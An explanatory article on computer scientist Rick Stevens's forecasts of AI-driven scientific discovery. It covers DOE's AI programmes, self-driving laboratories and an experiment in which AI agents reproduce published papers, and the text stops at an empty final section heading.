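# Rick Stevens's forecasts of AI-driven scientific discovery

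## Who Rick Stevens is and what kinds of forecast he makes

Rick Stevens is a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, who has predicted since 2019 that artificial intelligence (AI) will take over a growing part of scientific research. He expects AI to first help scientists read, calculate and write code, and later to plan and carry out whole studies with little human help. He also makes forecasts about laboratories in which robots run the experiments, and about how much these changes would speed up science.

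Rick Stevens has worked at Argonne National Laboratory since 1982 and is its associate laboratory director for computing, environment and life sciences, according to the laboratory's *Rick L Stevens*. He is also a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago. The September agenda of the HPC User Forum (2026), a meeting for people who run and use supercomputers, still listed him with his Argonne title. He previously directed Argonne's mathematics and computer science division. He also headed TeraGrid, a National Science Foundation project that linked supercomputers across the United States, from 2000 to 2004, according to UChicago Argonne LLC's *Rick L. Stevens*.

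Argonne is one of the US Department of Energy's (DOE) 17 national laboratories, research centres that the federal government funds and contractors usually manage. Their scientists take on work too large or too slow for a university department, and the laboratories build instruments, such as supercomputers and X-ray sources, that outside researchers can use. The laboratories date back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In *Building the Future of AI*, Stevens (2026) put DOE's scientific staff at about 40,000, with roughly 30,000 experimentalists and 10,000 who work mainly by computation.

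### From the town halls to the Genesis Mission

In 2007 the laboratories held a series of open planning meetings, or town halls, about exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations a second. DOE's programme to build such machines grew out of those meetings. In 2019 Stevens helped to organise a similar series for AI. In his June slides, *AI for Science*, he invited people to four meetings between July and October, with about 200 people expected at each and a report for DOE's planners at the end. In July he gave the opening talk at a conference on research computing, where he pointed out that the 2007 report had not mentioned AI or machine learning, according to HPCwire's *PEARC19 Keynote Charts Path to Flipped Scientific Method of in Silico Advancement* (2019). By September 2023 the AI series had included seven meetings and more than 1,300 participants, from all 17 laboratories,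 over 30 universities and dozens of companies.

That count comes from Stevens's written statement to the Senate, *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023). The Committee on Energy and Natural Resources held a hearing on 7 September 2023 about recent advances in AI and DOE's role in keeping the United States competitive and secure. The committee's *Witness List* (2023) also includes David Turk, the deputy secretary of energy. The audience was sympathetic to DOE. The chairman, Joe Manchin, wanted the government to build on DOE's existing programmes "rather than creating duplicate new programs at other agencies", according to the American Institute of Physics report *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research*. Turk told the senators that DOE was proposing a major AI initiative that drew in part on a report six of the laboratories had published that summer. Stevens was a lead author of that report.

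Stevens asked for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He argued that the leading AI groups each had about 1,000 people working on a handful of models, and that only a large institution could match them. He also argued that DOE could not simply buy what it needed. He said companies would never train their models deeply on the laboratories' data, which he put at thousands of times the scientific data in the largest models. He added that some uses needed models whose training data were known and whose answers people could check, and that others had to run in secure or classified settings.

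The models in question are foundation models, large AI models that developers train once on broad data and then use for many tasks. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Models process text in tokens, units about as long as a short word. Stevens helped found the Trillion Parameter Consortium, an international group of laboratories, universities and companies that went public in November 2023. According to Business Wire's *New International Consortium Formed to Create Trustworthy and Reliable Generative AI Models*, the group aims to tackle the problems of building very large models for science. At the time, models that anyone could download were far smaller than a trillion parameters. Stevens told the consortium's 2025 conference that Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the first open model to reach that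 size.

Two years after the hearing, President Donald Trump created the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme to speed up research with AI, much like the effort Stevens had described. The executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Stevens repeated the comparison in GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE's Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*. The order directs DOE to combine its supercomputers and scientific data with new foundation models, AI agents and equipment for "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation" in one platform. The Department of Energy's official website, *Genesis Mission*, uses the more cautious phrase "AI for discovery, not automation" and gives the goal as doubling the productivity of American research within a decade.

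An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as code, files and computers. Corley (2026), in *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections*, described an example from a workshop in April 2026. A researcher typed a one-line request to train a model on Polaris, one of Argonne's supercomputers. In under two minutes, the agent wrote the program, logged in, moved the files, submitted the job, monitored it and returned a report. The task was a beginner's exercise in recognising handwritten digits. Corley noted that agents at the workshop had trouble telling a stalled job from a running one.

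A self-driving laboratory applies the same idea to physical experiments. Robots run the experiments, and software uses the results to choose the next one. *Inside Argonne's push toward autonomous scientific discovery*, from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a robot arm that slides along a rail, picks up solutions and places them in measuring instruments. Argonne currently uses the arm to make and test filtering membranes. If a sample misses the target, the software picks a different set of solutions and the arm starts again. Argonne uses the term "autonomous discovery" for the wider practice of having AI and robots do much of the planning, experimenting and analysis.

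Stevens directs the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), the part of the Genesis Mission that builds its models. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science* calls ModCon the cornerstone of the mission's work on models and data. All 17 laboratories take part. Sixteen early teams have been building models for particular fields, including nuclear reactors, the power grid, fusion and particle accelerators, while four core teams provide shared basic AI research, data standards, working methods, and agreements with companies. ModCon describes its models as "self-improving". Corley explained that in practice this means software that monitors a model's performance, detects when new experimental data have drifted away from what the model learned, and starts further training.

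### Four kinds of statement

Stevens's statements about the future include dated forecasts, conditional forecasts, aims, and resource estimates. These need different tests, and he often mixes them in a single talk.

Stevens's plainest dated forecast is on a June 2019 slide headed "In Ten Years…". In one of its six entries, he predicted that AI would become a common part of laboratory work, which readers can check by looking at laboratories in 2029. But the wording leaves room for dispute, because he did not define "common", and in two of the other entries he predicted only that a change would "begin".

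The slide just before it has no date and is headed "Things We Want To Do With AI In The Future". It lists "end-to-end automated science", in which AI would handle everything from planning a study to confirming and analysing the result. This is an aim, so it can be judged only by whether anyone has come closer to it. On the dated slide, Stevens was more modest about the same subject and expected only that scientists would pursue many questions "semi-autonomously". Combining the two slides would wrongly suggest that he promised full automation by 2029.

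Much of Stevens's Senate testimony is conditional. He wrote that if the country paid for a national project, the resulting systems would become "key assistants and autonomous tools" for research. His remark that a century of progress might fit into ten years is likewise conditional on "sufficiently powerful AI". Testing such a forecast requires first checking whether its condition was met, because a missing result is weak evidence against the forecast if nobody built what it depended on. Now that the Genesis Mission exists, the question is how close it comes to the scale he asked for. But he also wrote in the same statement that AI will speed up discovery tenfold or more in some cases, and he did not make that forecast conditional on a national project.

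In more recent talks, Stevens has estimated how much computing AI-driven science would need. AIwire's *TPC 2025 Session Overview* (2025) reports that in July 2025 he estimated each researcher would need two to four GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run, to have an assistant that works about a hundred times faster than a person. In 2026 he estimated that raising the productivity of DOE's 40,000 scientists and engineers by a factor such as two or five would take close to 100 trillion tokens a year, or about 2.5 billion per person. Measurement can check figures like these, and Stevens had some measurements of his own, having used about 20 billion tokens to have agents reproduce about a hundred published papers. Such estimates describe what a speed-up would require, but they are not evidence that it will happen. The 2025 estimate, for example, assumes that the assistant will be a hundred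 times faster than a person.

Some of his best-known lines are not forecasts. At the 2025 conference, according to BigDATAwire's *TPC25 Provides Glimpse at Future of AI-Powered Science* (2025), he asked what one scientist could do with 1,000 AI agents, each with the equivalent of an IQ of 140. He did not say when anyone would have them.

### His stake and his experience

Stevens benefits if people believe his forecasts, because predicting large gains from AI in science supports the case for programmes he helps to run. In 2023 he put the forecast and the request for money in the same document. He has said that he and his colleagues also use their resource estimates to work out how much the Genesis Mission should spend on people, tokens, machines and laboratories. Two of the mission's collaborators sell resources included in those estimates. OpenAI, which published his 2026 talk on its own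 forum, sells tokens, and Amazon, which he expected to pay for his next and larger experiment with agents, rents out computers. The mission's funding is also contentious among scientists. In an interview a year after the mission's launch, Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads it, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

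An interest of this kind is only a reason to check the forecasts. Stevens has sometimes spoken against his own interest. He told the senators that researchers should use commercial AI as much as possible wherever it was the best tool, even though he was asking for a public alternative. In 2019, when enthusiasm for deep learning was high, he said that the method needed too much data to be the long-term solution and could not yet produce explanations of what it had learned. He also warned the Senate that a small group working in secret could use AI to develop a chemical, biological or cyber threat. That warning is less of a concession than it looks, because he went on to recommend DOE as the "trusted neutral party" to assess such risks.

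Unlike most people who forecast the future of science, he also knows the work at first hand. He has led projects that compare deep learning models for cancer research and that build databases of disease-causing microbes. He took part in the exascale programme from the 2007 meetings until the machines arrived, so he has seen how long a national computing project takes. Since February 2026 he has run AI agents every day, giving them papers from the DOE laboratories to reproduce and stepping in when they get stuck. The agents run on some 20 computing systems, from the machines in his house to Aurora, Argonne's largest supercomputer. By the time of his 2026 talk they had worked through about 200 papers, so he could tell his audience where agents succeed and where they fail, for instance when a paper's code was never released.

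This experience is limited to computational research, which matters for Stevens's broader forecasts. He had his agents sort the papers by whether they needed experiments, and drew the ones to reproduce from those that did not. By his own count, about a quarter of DOE's scientists do computational research.

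## Self-driving laboratories

Most DOE scientists do experiments, and better software is of limited help while people still have to make and measure every sample by hand. Stevens expects robots and AI to take over much of that work.

### What Stevens forecast

In his July 2019 conference talk, Stevens described a "flipped scientific method" in which research would start on the computer and experiments would be "the last resort". His example, as HPCwire reported it, was a search for new drugs. A supercomputer would simulate some compounds, software would learn from the results and build a library of promising compounds, and most of the search would continue in simulation. Only a few compounds would need laboratory tests, which robots would carry out, perhaps in general-purpose facilities that scientists rent much as they rent computing from cloud companies. He set no date for the rented laboratories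 but expected experimental discovery to change dramatically within ten years.

By 2023, Stevens was describing the aim as speeding up discovery by "100x or even 1,000x". In his Senate testimony that September, he wrote that AI and robotics could raise the throughput of experimental science, meaning the number of experiments a laboratory completes in a given time, by "many orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). He added that this had led some people to imagine "science factories" that could work on anything from cancer drugs to semiconductors. A laboratory could run a thousand times as many experiments and make only a few more discoveries, so the claims about discovery and throughput need separate evidence.

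In July 2025, according to AIwire, Stevens predicted that researchers would combine capable robots with AI models that handle both language and images. These systems would run physical experiments and collect data with minimal human intervention. He did not say when this would happen or how much it would speed up research, so the forecast has to be judged by how much work people still do in these laboratories.

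### How the closed loop works

Argonne's Polybot, a robotic laboratory for electronic materials, works in a closed loop, using the results of one experiment to choose the next. In *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*, Dai, Chan and colleagues (2025) used it to improve a plastic that conducts both ions and electrons, a property useful in biosensors. They kept the plastic the same and looked for the best way to coat it onto a surface. They could vary the solution's concentration, the temperature, the coating speed and the width of tiny grooves in the surface, which gave 4,320 possible combinations.

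Polybot started with 21 combinations spread across the whole range, because the software needs some data before it can choose. From those results it built a statistical model that gave every untested combination a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty. It then proposed the combination with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a new sample would beat the best one so far, counting a worse sample as zero. A combination can rank high because its predicted score is good, or because its margin of uncertainty is wide enough that a very good result remains possible.

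Next the software turns the proposal into commands for particular machines. The robots prepare the solution, coat and heat the film, and build a transistor on it. Instruments measure the film's thickness from its colour and record the transistor's electrical response, and a program combines both measurements into one score. The software updates its model with that score and chooses the next experiment.

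Laboratories increasingly use language models to handle the instructions, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), and this makes the planning step riskier. A model's mistake may do little harm as text on a screen, but as a command to a robot it can break equipment, waste scarce material or endanger people.

### More experiments per day, or fewer experiments in all

The loop can save time in two ways. Robots can run more experiments per day, since they work at night and handle many samples at once. The software can also reach the goal in fewer experiments by choosing them well. These gains multiply, so a laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments per day and needs only a sixth as many finishes in one-sixtieth of the time.

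Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed the evidence for the saving in experiments. They used an acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments needed by a reference method ÷ experiments needed by the software

The factor compares how many experiments random choice and the software need to reach the same result. If random choice takes 60 experiments and the software takes ten, the factor is six. Six was also the median in the reviewed studies, where factors ranged from 1.3 to 100. Only about 40% of the 111 papers identified on self-driving laboratories had tried to measure this benefit.

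The factor of 100 matches the lower end of Stevens's aim, but it came from a simulated search. A team built a computer model from earlier experiments on metal films, and in that model the software needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples. Only seven of the 33 factors in the review came from new physical experiments, and those ranged from 2.5 to 56.

The software is also usually compared with choosing experiments at random, which is a weak baseline because few scientists work that way. In one study, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, while the software needed ten. Another study compared software with 50 chemists on a harder problem with ten dimensions. The chemists got 15% higher yields in the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none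 of the chemists did. The advantage of good software tends to grow with the number of settings, so the simplest cases probably understate it.

Self-driving laboratories have to choose their experiments well because there can be far too many candidates to test. Peptides, for example, are short chains of amino acids, and some of them kill bacteria that resist antibiotics. In a 2023 Argonne article, Casey Stone estimated that testing every candidate sequence at one a minute would take about 31,000 years, which implies some 16 billion sequences. A laboratory 1,000 times faster, at the top of Stevens's range, would still need 31 years. To finish in three years, a laboratory would have to be about 10,000 times faster, or test ten sequences a minute and use software to rule out 999 of every 1,000 beforehand.

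The software can find effective peptides without testing every sequence only if similar sequences behave in similar ways. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, it needed more experiments when the property changed more sharply between neighbouring points. A few effective peptides scattered among billions of useless ones would be hard to find this way. The best peptide may also be among the sequences that were never tested.

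Stevens's flipped method can also avoid tests by discarding candidates in simulation before the robots start. In August 2026, Argonne announced a team of AI agents that run a complex kind of materials simulation from start to finish (Argonne National Laboratory, *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials*, 2026).

### Argonne's own laboratories

Argonne National Laboratory calls its self-driving laboratories Robotic Autonomous Platforms for Innovative Discovery (RAPID). Argonne's *About Autonomous Discovery* lists three. RAPID-200 is for chemistry and materials, RAPID-350 is for screening compounds that act on living things, including antimicrobial peptides, and RAPID-446 is for designing proteins and the reaction pathways inside cells. Staff first rehearse new procedures in a separate prototyping laboratory, using water or other harmless liquids.

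Argonne National Laboratory says this combination of AI and robotics could speed up discovery by tens to hundreds of times. In the same article, which AZoM reproduced in July 2026 as *Smart Laboratories Use Autonomous Technology to Uncover New Scientific Material*, Argonne concedes that the whole system does not yet work faster than a human scientist. Its advantage so far is that it can run overnight. Other DOE laboratories make similar projections. In *AI Agents Drive Autonomous Research at PNNL*, Steven Ashby wrote that his laboratory's agents "might" make research 100 times faster, with a person still managing the experiment and its safety.

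RAPID-200 has nonetheless produced scientific results. In Argonne National Laboratory's *Q&A with chemist Ilya Shkrob on autonomous discovery at Argonne*, Shkrob described thousands of experiments on flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid whose molecules must stay stable for thousands of hours. His team found promising candidates, but also found that the molecules stopped improving beyond a certain point. He said no human team could have done so many experiments in a reasonable time, but he gave no measured comparison. He also said the work is still limited by the need to make and track a sample of every material tested, which means 10,000 samples for 10,000 materials. A truly autonomous system would have to run for days without help, which he described as a goal not yet reached.

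In Polybot's study of the conducting plastic, the results stopped improving after 12 trials chosen by the software. A second program, the "AI advisor", detected this, recommended a different prediction method, and reported which settings mattered most. The scientists switched methods and widened the range of coating speeds, and about 20 trials later Polybot made its best sample. The search took 64 trials, or 1.5% of the possible combinations.

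The best sample scored 150% higher than films made by spin-coating, the usual method. Much of that gain came before the software had chosen any samples. The best of the 21 starting samples scored about two-thirds higher than the spin-coated films, and the guided search then raised the best score by another 50%. The advisor clearly helped, since scores kept falling when Dai and colleagues continued with the old prediction method. The search found a better material, but these comparisons do not show how much longer a skilled chemist would have taken to find it.

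The design also leaves decisions to people. Jie Xu, one of the study's leaders, said that AI "falters at decision-making" when it has few data points, according to Dailing, in *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control*. Her colleague Henry Chan contrasted the approach with work on AI that improves itself, and said he wanted people and software to make discoveries together. Argonne National Laboratory's *"AI adviser" accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials* explains that people also examined ten representative samples with X-rays and other methods, partly at another national laboratory, and found that wider spacing between the plastic's layers and thinner fibres improved performance.

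Polybot can work this way because its engineers built a fixed station for every task. Most laboratories lack such stations, and Argonne's Robot Scientific Assistant project (RoSA), part of the Genesis Mission, is meant for those laboratories. The press covered the project in May 2026. Researchers will record scientists carrying out procedures while wearing sensors, then use the recordings to train models that let robots copy the movements. They will also sort common tasks by difficulty and precision and match each to a fixed, humanoid or hybrid robot. Nicola Ferrier, who works on the project, hopes to show within a year that such tasks can be done five times as efficiently, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne researchers to develop learning-based robots as step toward a scientific assistant*.

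That fivefold gain is a target. The team will test its robots in a virtual laboratory, so success would not show how well they handle spilled liquids or a stuck lid in a real one. Ilke Arslan, who helps lead Argonne's work on autonomous discovery, thinks humanoid robots carrying test tubes around a laboratory may be 10 to 15 years away.

### Results from other laboratories

The largest measured result comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs a robotic laboratory in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 model to that laboratory. They aimed to lower the cost of making a protein in a mixture of cell contents and chemicals, without living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, a program checked that the machines could make them, and robots mixed, incubated and measured them. GPT-5 then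 analysed the results, wrote notes on its reasoning and designed the next round.

After six rounds in six months, the protein cost $422 a gram, down from $698 in the best earlier work, and the yield per litre was 27% higher. The team counted 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates.

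Both companies sell products used in the experiment, and people were more involved than the word "autonomous" implies. Staff prepared and loaded the chemicals, and changed several that the robots could not dispense accurately. After the third round, they introduced a new DNA template and a better way of preparing the cell contents, then gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that held the previous record. Results improved sharply in the next round, but the study cannot separate GPT-5's contribution from the staff's. OpenAI notes that the result covers only one protein and one production system.

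The experiment measured a fall in cost, and no human team did the same task for a comparison of speed. But it does show how much robots can test. They tested 29,527 mixtures in six months, or about one every nine minutes. Because each mixture was tested four times and the team added controls, that works out to about one test well every minute and a half. Stone's one peptide a minute was therefore a demanding pace, even allowing for time when the robots stood idle. At Ginkgo's rate, nearly all of the 10,000-fold gain would have to come from choosing what to test.

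Stevens's 2019 idea of renting robots like computers fits this experiment better. Ginkgo calls its facility a cloud laboratory, and OpenAI used it remotely through software. The flipped method, which treats physical tests as a last resort, fits less well because GPT-5 improved the mixtures through tens of thousands of physical tests. There is less reason to hold off on testing when tests are this cheap.

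The results of a fast loop are also only as reliable as its measurements. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, became well known for claims that it had made new ones. In January 2026 its team published a correction that revised claims about which materials were new and how the syntheses had turned out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore treats A-Lab as evidence that such a system can be built, but does not rely on its count of new materials.

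In July 2026, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* concluded that the best-funded projects each lacked a different part of autonomous discovery. The systems that reasoned most independently needed people to run the physical experiments, and those that completed the whole discovery loop without people did so only on computers. The OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment is nearly an exception, but people chose the problem and improved the procedure during the experiment.

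The work closest to Stevens's 2025 forecast is *Self-Building Labs* (October 2026), in which Bai, Zhao and colleagues had AI agents develop the robot skills needed for a new experiment. Specialist engineers usually do this job. The agents built virtual copies of the equipment from images and documents, practised in simulation, and then refined the skills on real machines. The robots then made quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals, in 96 wells and 19 robotic stages. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans. The team has not yet tested whether reusing these skills reduces engineering work and human intervention.

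The same month, DOE chose four projects led by national laboratories to develop robotics for a wide range of scientific work, according to *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026). People are still on call even where robots work around the clock. Sisson (2026) reported in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that graduate students handle some of the repairs remotely.

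## From AI assistant to autonomous researcher

Robots can take over the manual work of research, but Stevens also expects AI to take over more of the thinking, such as choosing questions, planning how to answer them and judging the results. His earliest dated forecast on the subject is the ten-year list of June 2019, which runs to 2029.

### The ten-year list

In one of his six entries, Stevens predicted that AI would become a common part of laboratory activities, and for people who work at a computer this has largely come true. Argonne National Laboratory reports that its staff have tried commercial coding tools on problems from dark matter to nuclear power plants. Skill in using the tools is spreading more slowly than the tools themselves. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory held a clinic on AI agents for people from eight DOE laboratories and sites. In remarks published by the laboratory,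 Jason Bernstein, one of its data scientists, said at the clinic that many people hear AI can speed up their work "but they don't know how to accomplish this."

Another entry was "Simulation and AI Approaches Merge". ALCF, Argonne's supercomputing centre, reported that the laboratory's weather model AERIS, which has about a billion parameters, made stable forecasts up to 90 days ahead and beat conventional models in tests. AERIS learns from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, so it is as much an alternative to simulation as a merger with it. Argonne's agents that run materials simulations from start to finish are closer to what Stevens described.

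There is less sign that "Learned Models Begin to Replace Data". Stevens imagined scientists querying a trained model instead of searching a data set. MAG-GPT, a model for finding new magnetic materials, still searches a curated collection of data before answering, though DOE's *Advances In AI for Science* (2026) credits it with making targeted searches more than 100 times faster. Stevens's prediction that models would replace many experiments has come only partly true, since some self-driving laboratories have used AI to run more experiments.

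The entry most relevant to autonomous research, "Many Questions Pursued Semi-Autonomously at Scale", is already close to true in computational work. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on the data and code behind 4,452 economics publications. For 923 articles, it developed an extension that the original authors had not published but that fitted their aims and assumptions. The work was semi-autonomous in that people designed the workflow and chose the material. Stevens's own examples were searches for materials, molecules and new physics, where the need for physical experiments still holds the work back.

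The sixth entry, on theory, came true early. Stevens predicted that AI would begin "to contribute to advancing theory", and in October 2026 AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices can take 2^n steps, which for 100 variables is about a million trillion trillion. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, some faster methods might exist, but in the worst case the time would still grow exponentially.

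Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) by presenting a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core algorithm with no human input. The result has also been proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every choice unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The discovery removes the basis for many results about which problems are hard, but OpenAI's algorithm will not solve any real problem faster.

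In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was written in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), so this was a less autonomous result than the 3-SAT algorithm.

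Both results settled questions people had already asked. On the undated slide of aims, Stevens also hoped for AI that could generate new theories where existing ones have problems. That is harder, and a computer cannot check a new theory of physics the way it checks a proof.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Stevens was less accurate about how AI would improve. According to BigDATAwire, he and others in the Trillion Parameter Consortium had expected models of 20 to 30 trillion parameters by 2025. That forecast failed, and in July 2025 Stevens was still welcoming the first open model with one trillion parameters.

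The main obstacle was computing time. In a May 2024 talk reported in AIwire's *The Future of AI in Science* (2024), Stevens said that a trillion-parameter model would need several months to train on 20 trillion tokens, using a machine that performs 10 billion billion calculations a second. A common rule of thumb, that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, gives about four and a half months. A model 20 times larger would take more than seven years on the same machine with the same amount of text. Developers usually increase the training text along with the model, and with 20 times as much text the job would take about 150 years.

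Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, gave an even higher estimate at the consortium's 2025 conference. He said that going from one trillion parameters to 20 trillion would need several thousand times as much computing, which nobody could afford "unless you're [Elon] Musk". He favoured a group of models that divide the work, and the new reasoning models.

A reasoning model learns to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Franck Cappello, a colleague of Stevens at Argonne, dated the shift to such models to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. He told a workshop at the European weather centre ECMWF that models had until then improved mainly because developers made them and their training sets larger. Ian Foster, also of Argonne, showed the 2025 conference that reasoning models had gone in six months on one benchmark from the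 level of a person with a PhD in another field to that of a person with a PhD using Google. AIwire reported that Stevens pointed to a reasoning model of only 32 billion parameters that was good at coding and ran easily on his laptop.

Stevens wrongly forecast the size of future models. He had cared about size because he expected it to make models more capable, and they became more capable anyway. The mistake matters more for his plans than for his forecasts about research, because the case for a national effort rested partly on how few institutions could build the largest models.

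### DOE's own models and commercial ones

In 2023, Stevens told the Senate that DOE had to build its own models because of its data, its security requirements and its need for answers that people could check. Argonne's main attempt at a general model for science was AuroraGPT, named after the supercomputer. But Stevens did not mention AuroraGPT when he described his agents in 2026. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT or on a competitor that he jokingly called "the Arch Enemy" in front of his OpenAI hosts.

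DOE's plans have also moved away from what he wanted in May 2024, when he proposed one large model for each of six broad areas, such as materials design or the control of complex systems, and said "not many models, not tiny models". By July 2025 he described a platform in which large reasoning models would use specialised models, simulation codes and automated laboratories. The Genesis Mission follows this second plan. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) describe the mission's models as a combination of "frontier industry capability" and DOE's expertise. DOE signed initial agreements with 24 companies in December 2025, according to AIP.

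None of this refutes his argument about data and security. He gave his agents published papers, which commercial models can read as well as any other model can. By his account, more than half of the work done at DOE's laboratories never appears in the open literature, and a commercial model is unlikely to have learned from it. What he did in 2026 also fits his advice to the senators to use commercial AI wherever it was the best tool, although it became the best tool for more of the work than his case for a national project implied.

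### From assistant to "co-designer"

In his May 2024 talk, Stevens described an assistant that "works with you 24/7". A scientist could email, text or yell at it, and it would take general instructions, work towards a goal and check in when necessary. He then used an example to show why people should not trust such an assistant yet. He had asked GPT-4 for a program to solve the drift-diffusion equations, which describe how electric charges move through a semiconductor. The program ran and produced answers, but Stevens asked who could check them and how many people that would take.

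A program that runs without crashing can still contain a mistake in the physics, and finding it may take an expert as long as writing the program would have. If an AI assistant produces work day and night, checking that work soon takes more time than the assistant saves. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes validation as the new bottleneck in science. Stevens has worked on part of this problem. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, proposes a method for evaluating AI models as research assistants.

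By 2025 he was claiming much more. In the abstract of a talk in *Reinventing Discovery*, Stevens (2025) claims that leading models "no longer merely assist scientists" but help design "which questions to pursue" and how to pursue them. In July he had supported a similar claim with two examples. Models had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI's Deep Research had turned a single slide of chemical structures into an 18-page review in about ten minutes. These results are impressive, but neither shows a model choosing a good question, because the Olympiad's organisers set the problems and Stevens chose the slide.

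A better example is Robin, an AI system from the research organisation FutureHouse. According to Undark (2026), Robin searched the literature, identified a possible drug for a condition that causes loss of sight, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data. Which disease deserves the effort is a separate question. Stanford HAI's *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center* quotes the astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, who said at a Stanford event, "AI changes what problems are tractable, but it doesn't tell us what problems matter."

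The round-the-clock assistant, at least, arrived quickly. Stevens runs his own agent on OpenClaw, one of the agent platforms that Zheng (2026) taught at an Argonne course in *Agentic Tools Part 1*. According to Duraisamy (2026), in *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18*, Stevens said privately in February 2026 that the Genesis Mission should be "Openclaw for Science". The next month he began testing what such an agent could do.

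### The replication experiment

Stevens asked his agents to reproduce published papers, the same assignment he gives graduate students in training. The agents first collected the open papers from ten DOE laboratories, about 100,000 of the roughly 250,000 published since 2000. They then chose at random among the computational ones. Stevens did not filter the papers by field or computing needs, and the selection covered about 20 fields.

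He handed over the papers in batches of about ten. His main agent created others to share the work, so about 20 were usually active. For each paper, the agents made a plan, installed the software and looked for the data. If the original code was unavailable, they looked for a similar open program or, failing that, wrote their own. They then ran the calculations, worked through the paper section by section and compared the results with the published ones.

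A scoring agent rated each attempt out of ten for coverage, or how much of the paper the agents had reproduced, and for agreement, or how closely their numbers and figures matched the paper's. Coverage averaged about 7.5 and agreement about 8. The agents had completed about 200 papers by the time of the talk, but some of the slides dated from when they had completed 67, so the averages may describe only those 67.

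Only theory papers received perfect scores, because the agents just had to derive formulas or carry out an analysis. If a paper had open code and public data and its calculations could run on a workstation, the agents could almost always reproduce it. They failed when the code was proprietary, when they could not rebuild a model, when a paywall blocked them or when the calculation was too large for Stevens to pay for. Sometimes they succeeded after an initial failure. For one combustion study, the agents' first simulations had the wrong kind of gas flow and the fuel would not ignite. They found the problem, switched to another version of the code and reproduced the result after a couple of hundred GPU hours.

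Some attempts failed because the paper was wrong. One of the first attempts was on a machine-learning study published days earlier. The agent noticed that the supplementary files were missing and emailed the authors, who sent them a day later. It still could not reproduce one result. Stevens suggested that it look for a mistake the authors might have made, and after about a hundred tries it found one that reproduced their figures exactly. The exact match is strong evidence that the authors made that mistake, because a wrong guess would be unlikely to produce it. Stevens concluded that journals should consider building replication into peer review.

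Schwartz and colleagues found many more possible problems in economics, where their workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy may be trivial, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

Stevens's scores are hard to interpret because agents wrote the marking scheme and did the marking, and he specified only a scale of one to ten. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, built an automatic marker for the same kind of task and found that it agreed with human judges. But Stevens reported no such comparison, so an 8 from his marker might be a 6 from an expert in the field.

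He also helped when the agents got stuck, and in his best example he made the decisive suggestion. He did not say how many of the 200 papers needed help, so readers cannot judge how autonomous the agents were.

Replication is also easier than discovery. A published paper supplies the question, the method and the answer, so an agent can tell when it has gone wrong and try again. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* defines an assistant as a system that supports research under close human direction, and an AI Scientist as one that also forms, tests and revises hypotheses. Stevens's agents need less direction than such an assistant, but they did not have to form their own hypotheses in the experiment. He estimates that original work would take 10 to 30 times as much effort as replication.

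### Do agents reason like scientists?

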